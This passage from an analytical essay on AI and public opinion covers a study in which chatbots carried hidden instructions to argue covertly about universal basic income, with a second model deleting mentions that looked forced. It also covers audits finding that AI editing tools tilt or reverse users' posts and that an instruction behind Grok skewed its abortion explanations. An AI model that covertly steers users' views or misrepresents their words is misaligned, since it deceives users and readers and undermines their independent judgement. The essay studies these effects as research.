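- For the other 632, the assistant had no such instruction either, but after eight weeks they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

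The assistant had a hidden instruction to explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation and only if there was a natural opening. When UBI came up in a reply's closing paragraph, another AI model checked whether the mention looked forced, and the platform deleted the paragraph if it did.

A reviewer who saw one of these replies would probably have approved it, since someone worried about automation might well want to hear that UBI is one proposed remedy. It is less clear that the reply was individually acceptable, because an acceptable answer must not be deceptive and this assistant was hiding an aim, which the reviewer could not have discovered from the reply.

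### One point and twenty-one points

At the end, participants answered three questions about UBI. The researchers scored movement towards the assistant's side as positive. They also treated one question, about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no ballot and counted neutral answers as no.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
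| 95% interval | just below 0 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on the yes-or-no question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect of 0.034 was statistically significant on the researchers' preregistered test, which covered only movement in the intended direction. A test for movement in either direction would have narrowly missed significance. On the yes-or-no question, the data are about equally consistent with an assistant that changes nobody's answer and one that changes two answers in a hundred, but not with an effect anywhere near 21 points.

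Part of the explanation is that UBI seldom came up. Four in ten people with the covert assistant never had a conversation that mentioned it, and only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations did. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which nearly doubled that share.

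The rarity of the covert arguments can't explain the whole gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, its average effect on the people who heard an argument because of it was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

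The covert arguments were also short. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Length seems to matter a good deal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had chatbots and champion debaters argue the same British policy issues with members of the public. The chatbots moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale, with replies that averaged 294 words to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and typing speed, it did no better than coached debaters. An assistant that argues only in a passing sentence or two loses most of what makes chatbots persuasive.

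### One changed answer in 220 conversations

The one-point shift gives a rough estimate of the effect per conversation. People whom the assistant steered towards UBI had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, people whom it steered away had 1.8, and the average across the whole group was about 2.2. A hundred people therefore had about 220 such conversations, so a one-point shift amounts to about one changed answer per 220 conversations. The separate averages give a range from one per 180 to one per 300.

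This is a net figure. Three people changing their answers in the intended direction and two in the other would give the same result as one person changing. The figure also depends on which conversations we count. The assistant clearly argued its assigned side in only about 1.2 conversations per person, which gives one changed answer in 120 such conversations. The statistical uncertainty is larger than either of these differences. The interval runs from one changed answer in about 60 conversations to a net change in the opposite direction.

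The table of expected effects for the rent-control ballot was based on a 6 percent chance that an answer would flip its reader's vote. If the chance is instead one in 220, the expected transfer per answer in an even race falls from $200 to about $15.

We can't apply the result directly to a whole electorate, because the assistant argued against each person's own view and so pushed supporters one way and opponents the other. A company that wanted to win a ballot would push everybody the same way, and only people on the other side could change their votes in its favour. In an evenly divided state with three million voters, that is 1.5 million people. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by NPR, about half of American adults said they used chatbots. If half of those 1.5 million voters used the assistant, a one-point shift would change 7,500 votes.

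The interval around that estimate runs from 12,000 votes lost to about 28,000 gained. The Massachusetts housing measure would have passed if 16,662 more of its opponents had switched sides. The best estimate falls well short of that number, but the interval includes it. This comparison assumes that an effect on UBI would carry over to a housing ballot, where two campaigns would also be trying to persuade voters.

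The rent-control example requires a six-point shift among the voters who asked, which is more than the top of the interval. But those voters asked about the measure itself, so a pilot that Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform is a better comparison. They paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with the assistant, which was randomly instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give both sides equal weight. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, slightly more than the 0.15 that the rent-control example requires.

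So a slanted reply to a question on the subject can have several times the effect of weeks of passing remarks on another subject. But the pilot's slant was much heavier than a change in the order of sentences. The assistant was told not to volunteer any harms, and a fair reviewer might well have objected to even a single reply.

### Do small influences add up?

If shifts in opinion add up like the pain of Parfit's victims, people who hear more arguments should change their minds more. To test this, Velez and colleagues replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment with the hidden instruction switched on, and counted how often the assistant would have raised UBI. They then checked whether the covert instruction had more effect on people with higher counts. Simply comparing people who heard many arguments with people who heard few could have misled them, because people who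 often talk about jobs and money may differ from others in many ways.

The estimated effect was no larger for people with more predicted openings, even though the third with the most had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest had 0.78. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks.

This is weak evidence against the idea that every persuasive conversation shifts opinion by the same amount. The average person had 1.2 such conversations and moved by 0.034 standard deviations, so under that idea each conversation would have added about 0.03. The top third had about one more than the bottom third, and so should have moved about 0.03 further. The standard error of that comparison was roughly 0.045, so the experiment had only about a one in six chance of detecting the difference even if every conversation had the same effect.

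There is better evidence that opinions drift back. The covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a conversation suited to UBI in the last day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the last week. These groups were not randomised, since they depended on how people used the assistant, but fading would produce this pattern. In the social media pilot, where the comparison was randomised, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 by about nine weeks after the instructions ended.

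The effects of longer persuasive conversations fade too. In an experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot's effect on views about immigration fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale over five weeks, so 57 percent of it remained.

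Fading limits how far repeated pushes can go. Suppose an assistant moves a user by one unit every month, and 40 percent of any shift survives each month. Just after each push, the total approaches

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 units

and it never goes higher, even after ten years. Without fading it would reach 120 units. But if a tenth of each push stuck permanently, ten years would leave at least 12 units. The long-run danger therefore depends on whether the shifts fade away completely, and an experiment lasting a few months can hardly tell. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the effect was already so small.

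Glover's principle of divisibility, which gives similar acts equal shares of a harm, looks wrong for influences that fade. An answer given the day before an election may matter much more than the same answer given in August, which may have contributed nothing if the user has forgotten it by election day.

This does not make the no-difference argument work in the rent-control case, where each voter asked only one question and the effects added up across voters when the ballots were counted. Each ballot counts in full however many others are cast. The eight-week experiment tests whether many small influences on one person accumulate, as they did with the torturers' machines in the Bad Old Days. The argument that the tilted answers are a collective harm depends on small influences on many people, which the experiment does not test.

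### What the users noticed

People with the covert assistant were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary one to say that their assistant felt biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages.

The shift in their opinions may still have been imperceptible. These users noticed something about the assistant, which is different from noticing a change in their own opinions. A torturer's victim might see a hand on the switch without feeling any turn of it. And since the figures are averages, the people who sensed a bias may not be the people whose views shifted, and might even have been the ones who resisted. Participants had also learned from the consent form that they might meet persuasive material, so they may have been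 more alert than ordinary users.

The covert assistant seemed to arouse about as much suspicion as the open chatbot, relative to how much each changed opinions. People rated the open chatbot as 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chatbot that discussed autumn, which is about three and a half times its effect on their views of UBI. The ratio was about the same for the covert assistant. Both ratios are rough, especially the covert one, but they suggest that arguing less openly reduced persuasion and suspicion by similar proportions.

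Velez and colleagues find this reassuring because a company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the effort easier to detect and more likely to drive customers away.

### How much to worry

Several researchers think that experiments have made AI persuasion look more dangerous than it is, because participants, unlike voters, are paid for their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter by chatbot could cost campaigns $48 to $74, compared with $100 by traditional methods, but that campaigns would struggle to get many voters to talk to a chatbot.

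*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for effects in the 2026 midterm elections and found none. One campaign texted voters using a chatbot, and only 1.7 percent replied. Republicans bought about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is fair evidence against a huge effect but little evidence against a one-point effect, which would be hidden by a four-point polling error. A lean present in chatbots' answers all year also wouldn't show up as a late swing, because the polls would already have picked it up.

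Most of these arguments also concern campaigns, which must win a voter's attention before they can persuade her, whereas an assistant answering a question already has the user's attention. Velez and colleagues reply that people rarely ask about politics. They cite Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which reports that only 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude in one week of September were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for advice on whom or what to vote for.

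That week is a poor guide to the days when people decide how to vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting was above 5 percent on Election Day, about ten times that week's share. People were also much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures, where they had less other information. If a voter asks about rent control in the morning and votes that afternoon, the answer's effect has very little time to fade.

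Velez and colleagues note that effects of the size they found could matter in a close election, and that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use AI more. An occasional covert remark is a weak tool for a company that wants to shift a nation's opinion on one policy. But it might be enough to swing a vote decided by half a percentage point, though nobody could show afterwards that it had.

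### A hidden instruction and an accidental tilt

Blame is easier to assign here than in the rent-control case because the covert assistant's aim was deliberate. Somebody wrote the instruction, knew what it was for and could delete it, whereas an accidental tilt may not come from any single instruction.

Even in this experiment, some of the lean was unplanned. The instructions for and against UBI were matching versions of one template, which the researchers had adjusted because their first draft led the assistant to raise UBI four times as often when arguing in favour. Yet in the first week, 29 percent of the people assigned to hear arguments for UBI encountered the subject, compared with 16 percent of those assigned to hear arguments against it. Favourable arguments were easier for the assistant to work into a conversation, and when it argued against UBI it often began by acknowledging the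 benefits. A company that gave these matching instructions to two equal groups of users would still have produced more advocacy for UBI than against it.

The covert assistant also had to bring up a subject that the user had not mentioned, whereas an accidental tilt in the order or emphasis of answers is present whenever someone asks about the subject. The social media pilot may therefore be a better guide to the tilt's reach, though probably not to its strength.

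Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must show up in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and see when its replies change. That would work well for detecting an instruction that somebody adds later, but not a tilt that was there from the start, because the tilt wouldn't cause a change in the replies.

The experiment covered only UBI, but a chatbot could be slanted on dozens of issues. Velez and colleagues note that a general push to the left or right would give auditors more chances to catch it. It might also affect votes more, since voters choose candidates on many issues at once, but the experiment can't show how a slight shift on each of twenty issues would affect one vote. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. A determined company might achieve larger effects by training its model to persuade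 or by feeding it biased sources.

The participants were also scattered across three states. If some of them repeated the assistant's arguments to friends or relatives who were not in the study, the surveys would not have measured the effect on those people.

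## Posts edited by AI in a social network

AI can also influence people who never use it, through the posts that others write with its help. For more than two years LinkedIn had a button that rewrote users' posts. It is now replacing the button with a proofreading tool, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for tailoring lessons to each student. An AI editing button turns this into a post that begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI", and she publishes it because it is livelier than hers. She approved the edit, and it says nothing false. But if the same model makes millions of posts slightly more favourable in this way, the public will look keener on AI in schools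 to readers than it is.

### Edits that should have kept the meaning

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether models push posts in one direction by giving human-written texts on 13 contested topics to nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The models improved short Twitter posts in one task and turned single-sentence arguments into posts in the other. In both tasks, the researchers told the models to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning".

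When Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, edited Twitter posts to improve them, it shifted the opinions they expressed, on average, in favour of feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. In the drafting task, the models tended to shift arguments in favour of gun control.

Some posts ended up on the opposite side of the issue after editing. The table shows the percentage for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the experiment.

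| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | GPT: for to against | GPT: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

A Llama model, for example, turned a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder into one that ended with #ProChoice. Any fair reviewer would reject that edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues left such reversals out of their main results because few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view. The remaining edits stayed on the author's side of the issue, and many of them would look acceptable one at a time.

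Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, perhaps because they were trained on much the same internet data. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, had found a similar pattern when they asked eight models to write about 212 political issues without telling them to take a side. So a writer may not avoid the lean by switching to another company's tool.

An auditor can't reliably find the lean in a model's edits by asking the model for its opinion. Across models and topics, stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with the lean of the edits. On atheism, the models' answers to direct questions were favourable, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

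Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. The students' own revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic changed it more, and in a common direction, though not necessarily a political one. They changed the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and a grammar edit reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. LinkedIn's move to proofreading may therefore reduce the problem without ending it.

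### How software scored the opinions

Tsirtsis and colleagues judged the opinion in each post with software instead of human readers. The software turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of human-written texts labeled "in favor" and, separately, those labeled "against". A new text scores close to 1 if its embedding is much nearer the "in favor" average and close to 0 if it is much nearer the "against" average. They combined the scores from five embedding models and measured the lean of an edit by subtracting the score before the edit from the score after it.

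On human-written texts, this method identified the correct side for about 87 percent of Twitter posts and 90 percent of arguments. It was less accurate on feminism (82 percent) and gun control (83 percent).

The score reflects how confidently the software classifies a text as for or against, which is not quite the same as how strongly the author holds the view. In one post, the author asked Hillary Clinton to stop sending emails but promised to vote for her anyway. After an AI polished the post, its score rose from 0.72 to 0.98, although the author's support was no stronger. If clearer wording alone caused such changes, they would mostly cancel out, because posts in favour would score higher and posts against lower.

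A change of tone is harder to rule out. If AI makes posts more cheerful, and cheerful posts are closer to the "in favor" average, the scores will rise regardless of the politics. This might explain why Gemma's edits favoured both Clinton and Trump. It might also explain the exception, atheism, since many of the posts against it are expressions of faith. In one of them, someone worries about ending up as a vicar. A model added a request for prayers, and the score fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

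To check the scores, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, and the scores moved in the expected directions. So the scores respond to politics, but they may also respond to tone.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in Britain wrote paragraphs about political issues and then edited AI versions until these reflected their opinions. Another 10,017 people rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. With AI, the writers seemed much more optimistic, less angry and 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. This confirms that edits can change the opinion a reader sees even after the writer has checked them, but it does not confirm a lean in one direction, because opinions can be extreme on either side. In a follow-up experiment, telling the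 models to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the effect.

### A model of spreading opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled how a lean in the AI's edits might affect opinions as it passes from person to person. They adapted a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In each round, people read their neighbours' posts and form a new opinion that mixes their original one with the opinions the posts appear to express. Before anyone reads a post, the AI pulls it slightly towards a fixed position that it treats as neutral. People then write their next posts from their new opinions, and the AI edits those too.

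In symbols, person i's opinion in the next round is

x_i(t+1) = λ x_i(0) + (1 − λ) Σ_j W_ij y_j(t)

and the opinion that person j's edited post appears to express is

y_j(t) = m x_j(t) + (1 − m) ν

The weight λ is the person's stubbornness, or how much she sticks to her original view. W_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1. The AI pulls posts towards its neutral point ν with strength 1 − m, so it changes nothing when m is 1.

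The one-off tilt is how far a single round of editing would move the average of the original opinions, (1 − m) × (ν − average). If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the average opinion eventually shifts by the one-off tilt multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose that λ = 0.3, m = 0.8, ν = 0.7 and the average original opinion is 0.5. Then:

- the one-off tilt is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04;
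- the factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6;
- the lasting shift is about 0.064, so the average settles at about 0.564.

In the first round, the posts average 0.54 instead of 0.5. People give these posts a weight of 0.7, so their opinions rise by 0.028. Their next posts start from this higher level and the AI pulls them up again, which adds another 0.016, then 0.009, and so on. Each increase is 0.56 times the one before, and the increases total 0.064.

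With m = 0.8, the network amplifies the tilt only if λ is below about 0.44. If λ were 0.6, the factor would be about 0.6 and the lasting shift only 0.024.

The shift also persists only if the AI keeps editing. If it stopped, people's original views would draw them back, and in this example the shift would shrink by 30 percent each round. The model is compatible with the experiments in which the effects of chatbot persuasion faded, because here the AI renews its influence by editing every new post.

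### From a simulation to a real population

The formula assumes that the AI edits everybody's posts and pulls them all in the same simple way. Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations using the pull they had estimated from Gemma's edits. The simulated network had 81,306 Twitter users and about 1.8 million follower connections, and in the main runs the AI edited the posts of 60 percent of users. On abortion, the average opinion moved toward the side Gemma favoured, and it moved furthest when that side was slightly smaller than the other. The largest shift was 8.9 times the one-off tilt.

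This shift was simulated, not measured in a population. The follower connections were real, but Tsirtsis and colleagues made up the users' opinions, their stubbornness and which of them used the tool. In the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 would require λ to be about 0.1 or less, so users would have to give others' posts at least nine times the weight of their own original views. The simulation need not follow that formula, but its shifts were also larger when users were less stubborn.

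The assumption that 60 percent of users let AI edit every post implies heavy use, which is plausible on a single platform. Rogelberg cites an estimate by Pangram, a company that detects AI text, that more than 40 percent of LinkedIn's long-form posts were written entirely by AI, though presumably few of those posts are about abortion.

The model may understate the effect in one respect, because it leaves out any effect of an edit on the writer. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that writing with a biased autocomplete tool moved people's attitudes towards the tool's position.

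The model of Tsirtsis and colleagues may overstate the effect, since people may be far more stubborn than λ = 0.3 implies on subjects they care about. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), 711 people discussed divisive political topics in small groups, with AI suggesting messages to some of them. Only 6.4 percent changed their stance, though the sessions lasted just half an hour. But people with different opinions mixed more when the suggestions took account of the other members' views. The model can't represent this change in who talks to whom, because it keeps the connections fixed.

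Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, passed statements about red meat and health around a network of 25 positions. Opinions ended up closer together when AI filled half the positions than when people filled them all. But the researchers ran each of these versions only once, and the AI took part in the discussion instead of editing what people wrote. Nobody has yet measured how far a slant in AI edits spreads through a large network of real people.

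### People who never used the tool

In the model, a person's opinion changes only in response to what other people appear to say, so edits to her own posts do not affect it. If 60 percent of people in the worked example use the tool and are spread evenly through the network, the average opinion shifts by about 0.044, and non-users' opinions shift as much as users'. Someone who gives up the tool therefore protects her readers from its edits to her posts, but her own opinion still shifts.

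Röttger and colleagues found some experimental evidence of such an effect on readers when they showed paragraphs from their experiment to 7,996 new people. The AI versions moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did, and 2.9 points further where the AI had most changed how the writer came across. Readers moved towards whichever side the paragraph took, so these effects could cancel out across a population unless the edits lean one way.

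A user who clicks the button may consent to changes in her own post, but she can't consent on behalf of its readers. A defender of the tool could answer that persuasion doesn't require the reader's consent, since columnists and friends persuade people without asking permission.

People read a friend's post partly to learn what the friend thinks, and they judge how common a view is from many such posts. If AI makes each friend sound slightly more enthusiastic about a view than she is, readers misjudge both what their friends think and how common the view is, and they don't know to correct for the slant.

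The defender might reply that the friend approved the post, so it does express what she thinks. The main experiment by Röttger and colleagues partly supports this. Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63 percent of the time, in about half of those cases because it reflected their opinion better. But they edited the AI's text only 23 percent of the time. The AI also made them seem more extreme, and most disliked the idea of it doing that. Warning writers about this in a later experiment had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it.

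### When one edit's effect depends on the others

In this model every edit moves somebody's opinion a little, so there is no need to look for a threshold. But the size of each edit's effect is hard to state because it depends on how many other people use the tool. The table shows the worked example again, with users spread evenly through the network.

| Share of people who use the tool | Lasting shift in average opinion | Part added by the latest tenth of people |
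|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0089 | 0.0089 |
| 50% | 0.0378 | 0.0064 |
| 100% | 0.0636 | 0.0045 |

The first tenth of people to adopt the tool add about twice as much to the shift in opinion as the last tenth. The AI pulls a post less when the post is already close to the neutral point, and by the time the last tenth join, the AI's edits to everyone else's posts have brought opinion closer to that point. For the same reason, doubling the AI's pull to m = 0.6 would shift opinion by 0.097, less than twice the original 0.064.

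Glover's principle of divisibility would give each tenth of the users an equal share of the shift, 0.0064. This is too low for the first tenth to adopt the tool and too high for the last. If everybody adopts it at once, there is no first or last, and any tenth of the users can truthfully say that the shift would have been only 0.0045 smaller without them.

Parfit's method is to ask what would have happened without a given person's act. If we ask this about each user in a large network, the differences add up to about 0.043, only two thirds of the total shift. The remaining third is real, but no single user's difference includes it. Parfit's two gunmen are an extreme case of this. Together they kill a man, but neither makes a difference, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway.

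Edits could also reinforce one another. If an AI leaves firm opinions alone but tilts hesitant ones, its edits might do little until they have made more people hesitant, and then do much more. The differences that users make, measured one user at a time, could then add up to more than the total effect, and dividing that total equally would understate each user's effect.

The company that runs the tool can't cite these complications to minimize its own role. It chooses between a tool that leans and one that doesn't, and in the worked example that choice makes the full difference of 0.064. The policy makes a larger difference in this model than all the users' individual differences added together, so it adds something to the separate acts it produces, which defenders of the no-difference argument deny. Tsirtsis and colleagues' audit of Grok suggests that a company may also be able to change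 the lean by rewriting one line of instructions, and the researchers doubt that European law would prevent this.

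## Grok's explanations on X: one instruction behind many answers

Tsirtsis and colleagues audited the "Explain this post" button on X to find out whether a platform can change its AI's lean by changing the AI's instructions. When a user presses the button, the chatbot Grok writes three short points of context about the post. X has published the instructions behind the button, so outsiders can run them on any post.

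The instructions contain four guidelines for a good explanation:

- give only context that is directly relevant and also surprising, informative, educational or entertaining;
- avoid stating the obvious;
- offer "truthful and based insights", challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective;
- use relevant scientific evidence, preferably peer-reviewed.

"Based" is internet slang for outspoken and unconcerned about disapproval.

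The researchers gave Grok 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They asked for five explanations of each post and had GPT-5.4 classify each of the 1,170 resulting claims as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35 percent supported the post's side and 10 percent opposed it, compared with more than half and 4 percent for pro-life posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated a "support bias" of 0.24, meaning that a claim about a pro-life post was 24 percentage points more likely to support it than a claim about a pro-choice post was (95% interval 9 to 38). They also estimated an "opposition bias" of 0.04, because Grok contradicted pro-choice posts slightly more often than pro-life ones (interval 1 to 8 points).

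Together, the two biases imply that 1,000 explanations, split evenly between posts on each side, would contain about 420 more pro-life claims than pro-choice ones, out of 3,000 claims in total (14 percent).

The researchers then left out one guideline at a time. The guideline about context made Grok's claims more neutral, and the one about scientific evidence made them less neutral. Only the guideline about mainstream narratives clearly favoured one side. Adding it to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20 and the opposition bias by 0.05, and without it neither bias was statistically significant. On these figures, that guideline accounts for about 375 of the 420 extra pro-life claims.

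All the posts date from 2016 and cover a single topic, and with only 39 on each side, the audit would probably have missed a remaining support bias of 0.1. The pro-life posts may also have contained more material for Grok to use than the pro-choice ones. But the posts were the same with and without the guideline, so differences between the two sides' posts can't by themselves explain why the bias shrank.

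The guideline doesn't mention abortion. Perhaps Grok treated the pro-choice view as the mainstream narrative and looked for material against it. If so, whoever wrote the guideline may never have had abortion in mind. The researchers did not check whether Grok's claims were true or whether they changed any reader's opinion. But an accurate claim can still take a side, and one of the examples GPT-5.4 received for the pro-choice category is that modern abortion procedures are safe. A fair reviewer might therefore have approved many of these explanations one at a time.

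### Judging the instruction

Parfit's thousand torturers each make their own decision, whereas a single instruction shaped all of Grok's explanations on X. Whoever controls that instruction can compare the results with and without it. The difference is a surplus of about 375 pro-life claims in every 1,000 explanations. So the instruction could have a large effect on public opinion even if no single explanation has a noticeable one.

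This makes the no-difference argument much harder to use. A critic still has to show that the shift is bad, but no longer has to explain how something imperceptible could be bad.

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) gives the best-known case of one person who does many small things. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, for which he gets $10,000, but he may never turn it back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he seems to get the money for no extra pain. But at setting 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to have the device switched off.

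The self-torturer prefers every setting to the one before it, yet he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that his preferences form a loop, so he cannot rank the settings from best to worst. According to Chrisoula Andreou's *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Quinn advises picking an acceptable stopping point and sticking to it.

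Andreou has compared self-torture with damage to the environment. The philosopher Luke Elson writes in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) that people accept flights, food and air conditioning in return for tiny increases in greenhouse gases. Citing Andreou, Spiekermann argues that a short Sunday drive may do no perceptible harm, but it is part of something larger that the driver does. We can criticise her for a year's emissions even if not for one drive.

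Spiekermann thinks the puzzle is much harder when a different person performs each small act. A torturer who presses his button only once has no series of acts to be responsible for. The self-torturer's most obvious reason to stop is that he will suffer from his own choices, and this torturer doesn't have that reason.

One author, or at least one company, is behind all of Grok's answers. The case is simpler than Quinn's because the self-torturer has to resist temptation every week, whereas someone who writes a guideline decides once and software applies it to every answer. But any harm from the answers falls mainly on other people, as it does with the torturers, so self-interest alone may not persuade the company to stop.

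### Small changes to the policy

The self-torturer more closely resembles a company that keeps revising its assistant. Suppose each new version leans half a percentage point further than the last, and the company tests each version only against the one it replaces. Every version passes, but after twenty versions the assistant leans ten percentage points further than it did at the start.

White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds the same mistake in the self-torturer, who asks each week only whether another $10,000 is worth one more setting. He should compare the money and pain at each setting with those at every earlier setting, including 0. If he can't tell whether he has gone too far, he can compare settings that are further apart, such as every fiftieth, an idea White takes from the philosopher Erik Carlson. For a company, this would mean testing a new version against one from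 a year or two earlier.

There is no exact point at which a lean becomes too large. In the University of Reading article, Elson accepts that targets like eight hours' sleep or two degrees of global warming are somewhat arbitrary, but thinks we should still stick to them when the trade-offs begin to hurt. A company could likewise set a limit of two points and keep to it, even if 2.1 points would do no noticeable extra damage.

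### What any one answer should have been

A set of answers might be unfair even if every answer in it is fine, so judging the policy doesn't tell us what to think of a single answer. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose view White discusses, similarly argue that the self-torturer's whole series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice is. In their example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing won't stop her from finishing, but she won't finish if she browses for long enough.

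White objects that this gives the self-torturer too little guidance about any particular turn of the dial. He proposes that the self-torturer may turn the dial up a setting only if that step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset, whether or not he made one. If 300 is the highest setting worth reaching, he may go from 299 to 300 but not from 300 to 301.

White's rule can identify a wrong step because each setting builds on the one before. The answers about rent control do not build on one another, and any answer that puts landlords first could have come from an even-handed policy. If we apply the rule to the answers one at a time, they all pass, and none corresponds to setting 301.

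An even-handed policy can still prescribe how the assistant arrives at an answer. The assistant could choose at random which group to mention first. X could require Grok to support a pro-life post no more readily than a comparable pro-choice one. A biased procedure may produce the same answer, word for word, as a fair one, so a reader can object to the procedure without being able to point to a sentence that should have been different.

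### A tilt that nobody chose

X can delete a guideline that makes answers lean one way, but when the lean comes from training, there may be no instruction to delete and nobody may have chosen it. The company still chose to release the model, but that is different from choosing the lean.

White thinks we can hold people responsible for a whole course of action even if they never intended it as a whole. It is enough that they knew, or should have known, at the start that some ways of proceeding would be unreasonable. A company that offers an assistant to millions of people should know that its answers may favor one side of contested issues, since researchers have published many examples. It may not know which side they favor on rent control until it checks. We could blame it for failing to check, or for finding a bias and not correcting it, but not for setting out to influence votes.

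The company might reply that retraining a finished model costs too much. In an example from White, you promise to buy milk on the way home from work. The promise is minor, so if the nearest shop closed early, you could go home without the milk. But if you go to the pub first and miss closing time, you ought to walk to a shop that stays open late, because you are responsible for the inconvenience. A company that could have tested for a lean before releasing the model is similarly responsible for the expense of retraining it.

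Retraining may not be necessary, since Stray and colleagues evened out approval of GPT 5.4's answers with a simple instruction. If a one-sentence instruction can reduce the tilt, a company that knows about the tilt and doesn't correct it has chosen to keep it, however it arose.

### Published rules

Some companies publish part of their answering policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Several of its rules concern influence:

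- In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company says that it will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation.
- According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the models should avoid "steering users with an agenda".
- The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views, and another that tells the model to assume an objective point of view.

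The word "scaled" suggests that OpenAI has considered influence over many people. But that rule is about people who use the models to manipulate others. An accidental slant across millions of acceptable answers has no target or agenda, so the rules about manipulation and steering don't clearly apply. The objectivity rule comes closer to covering it, if applied to the whole set of answers.

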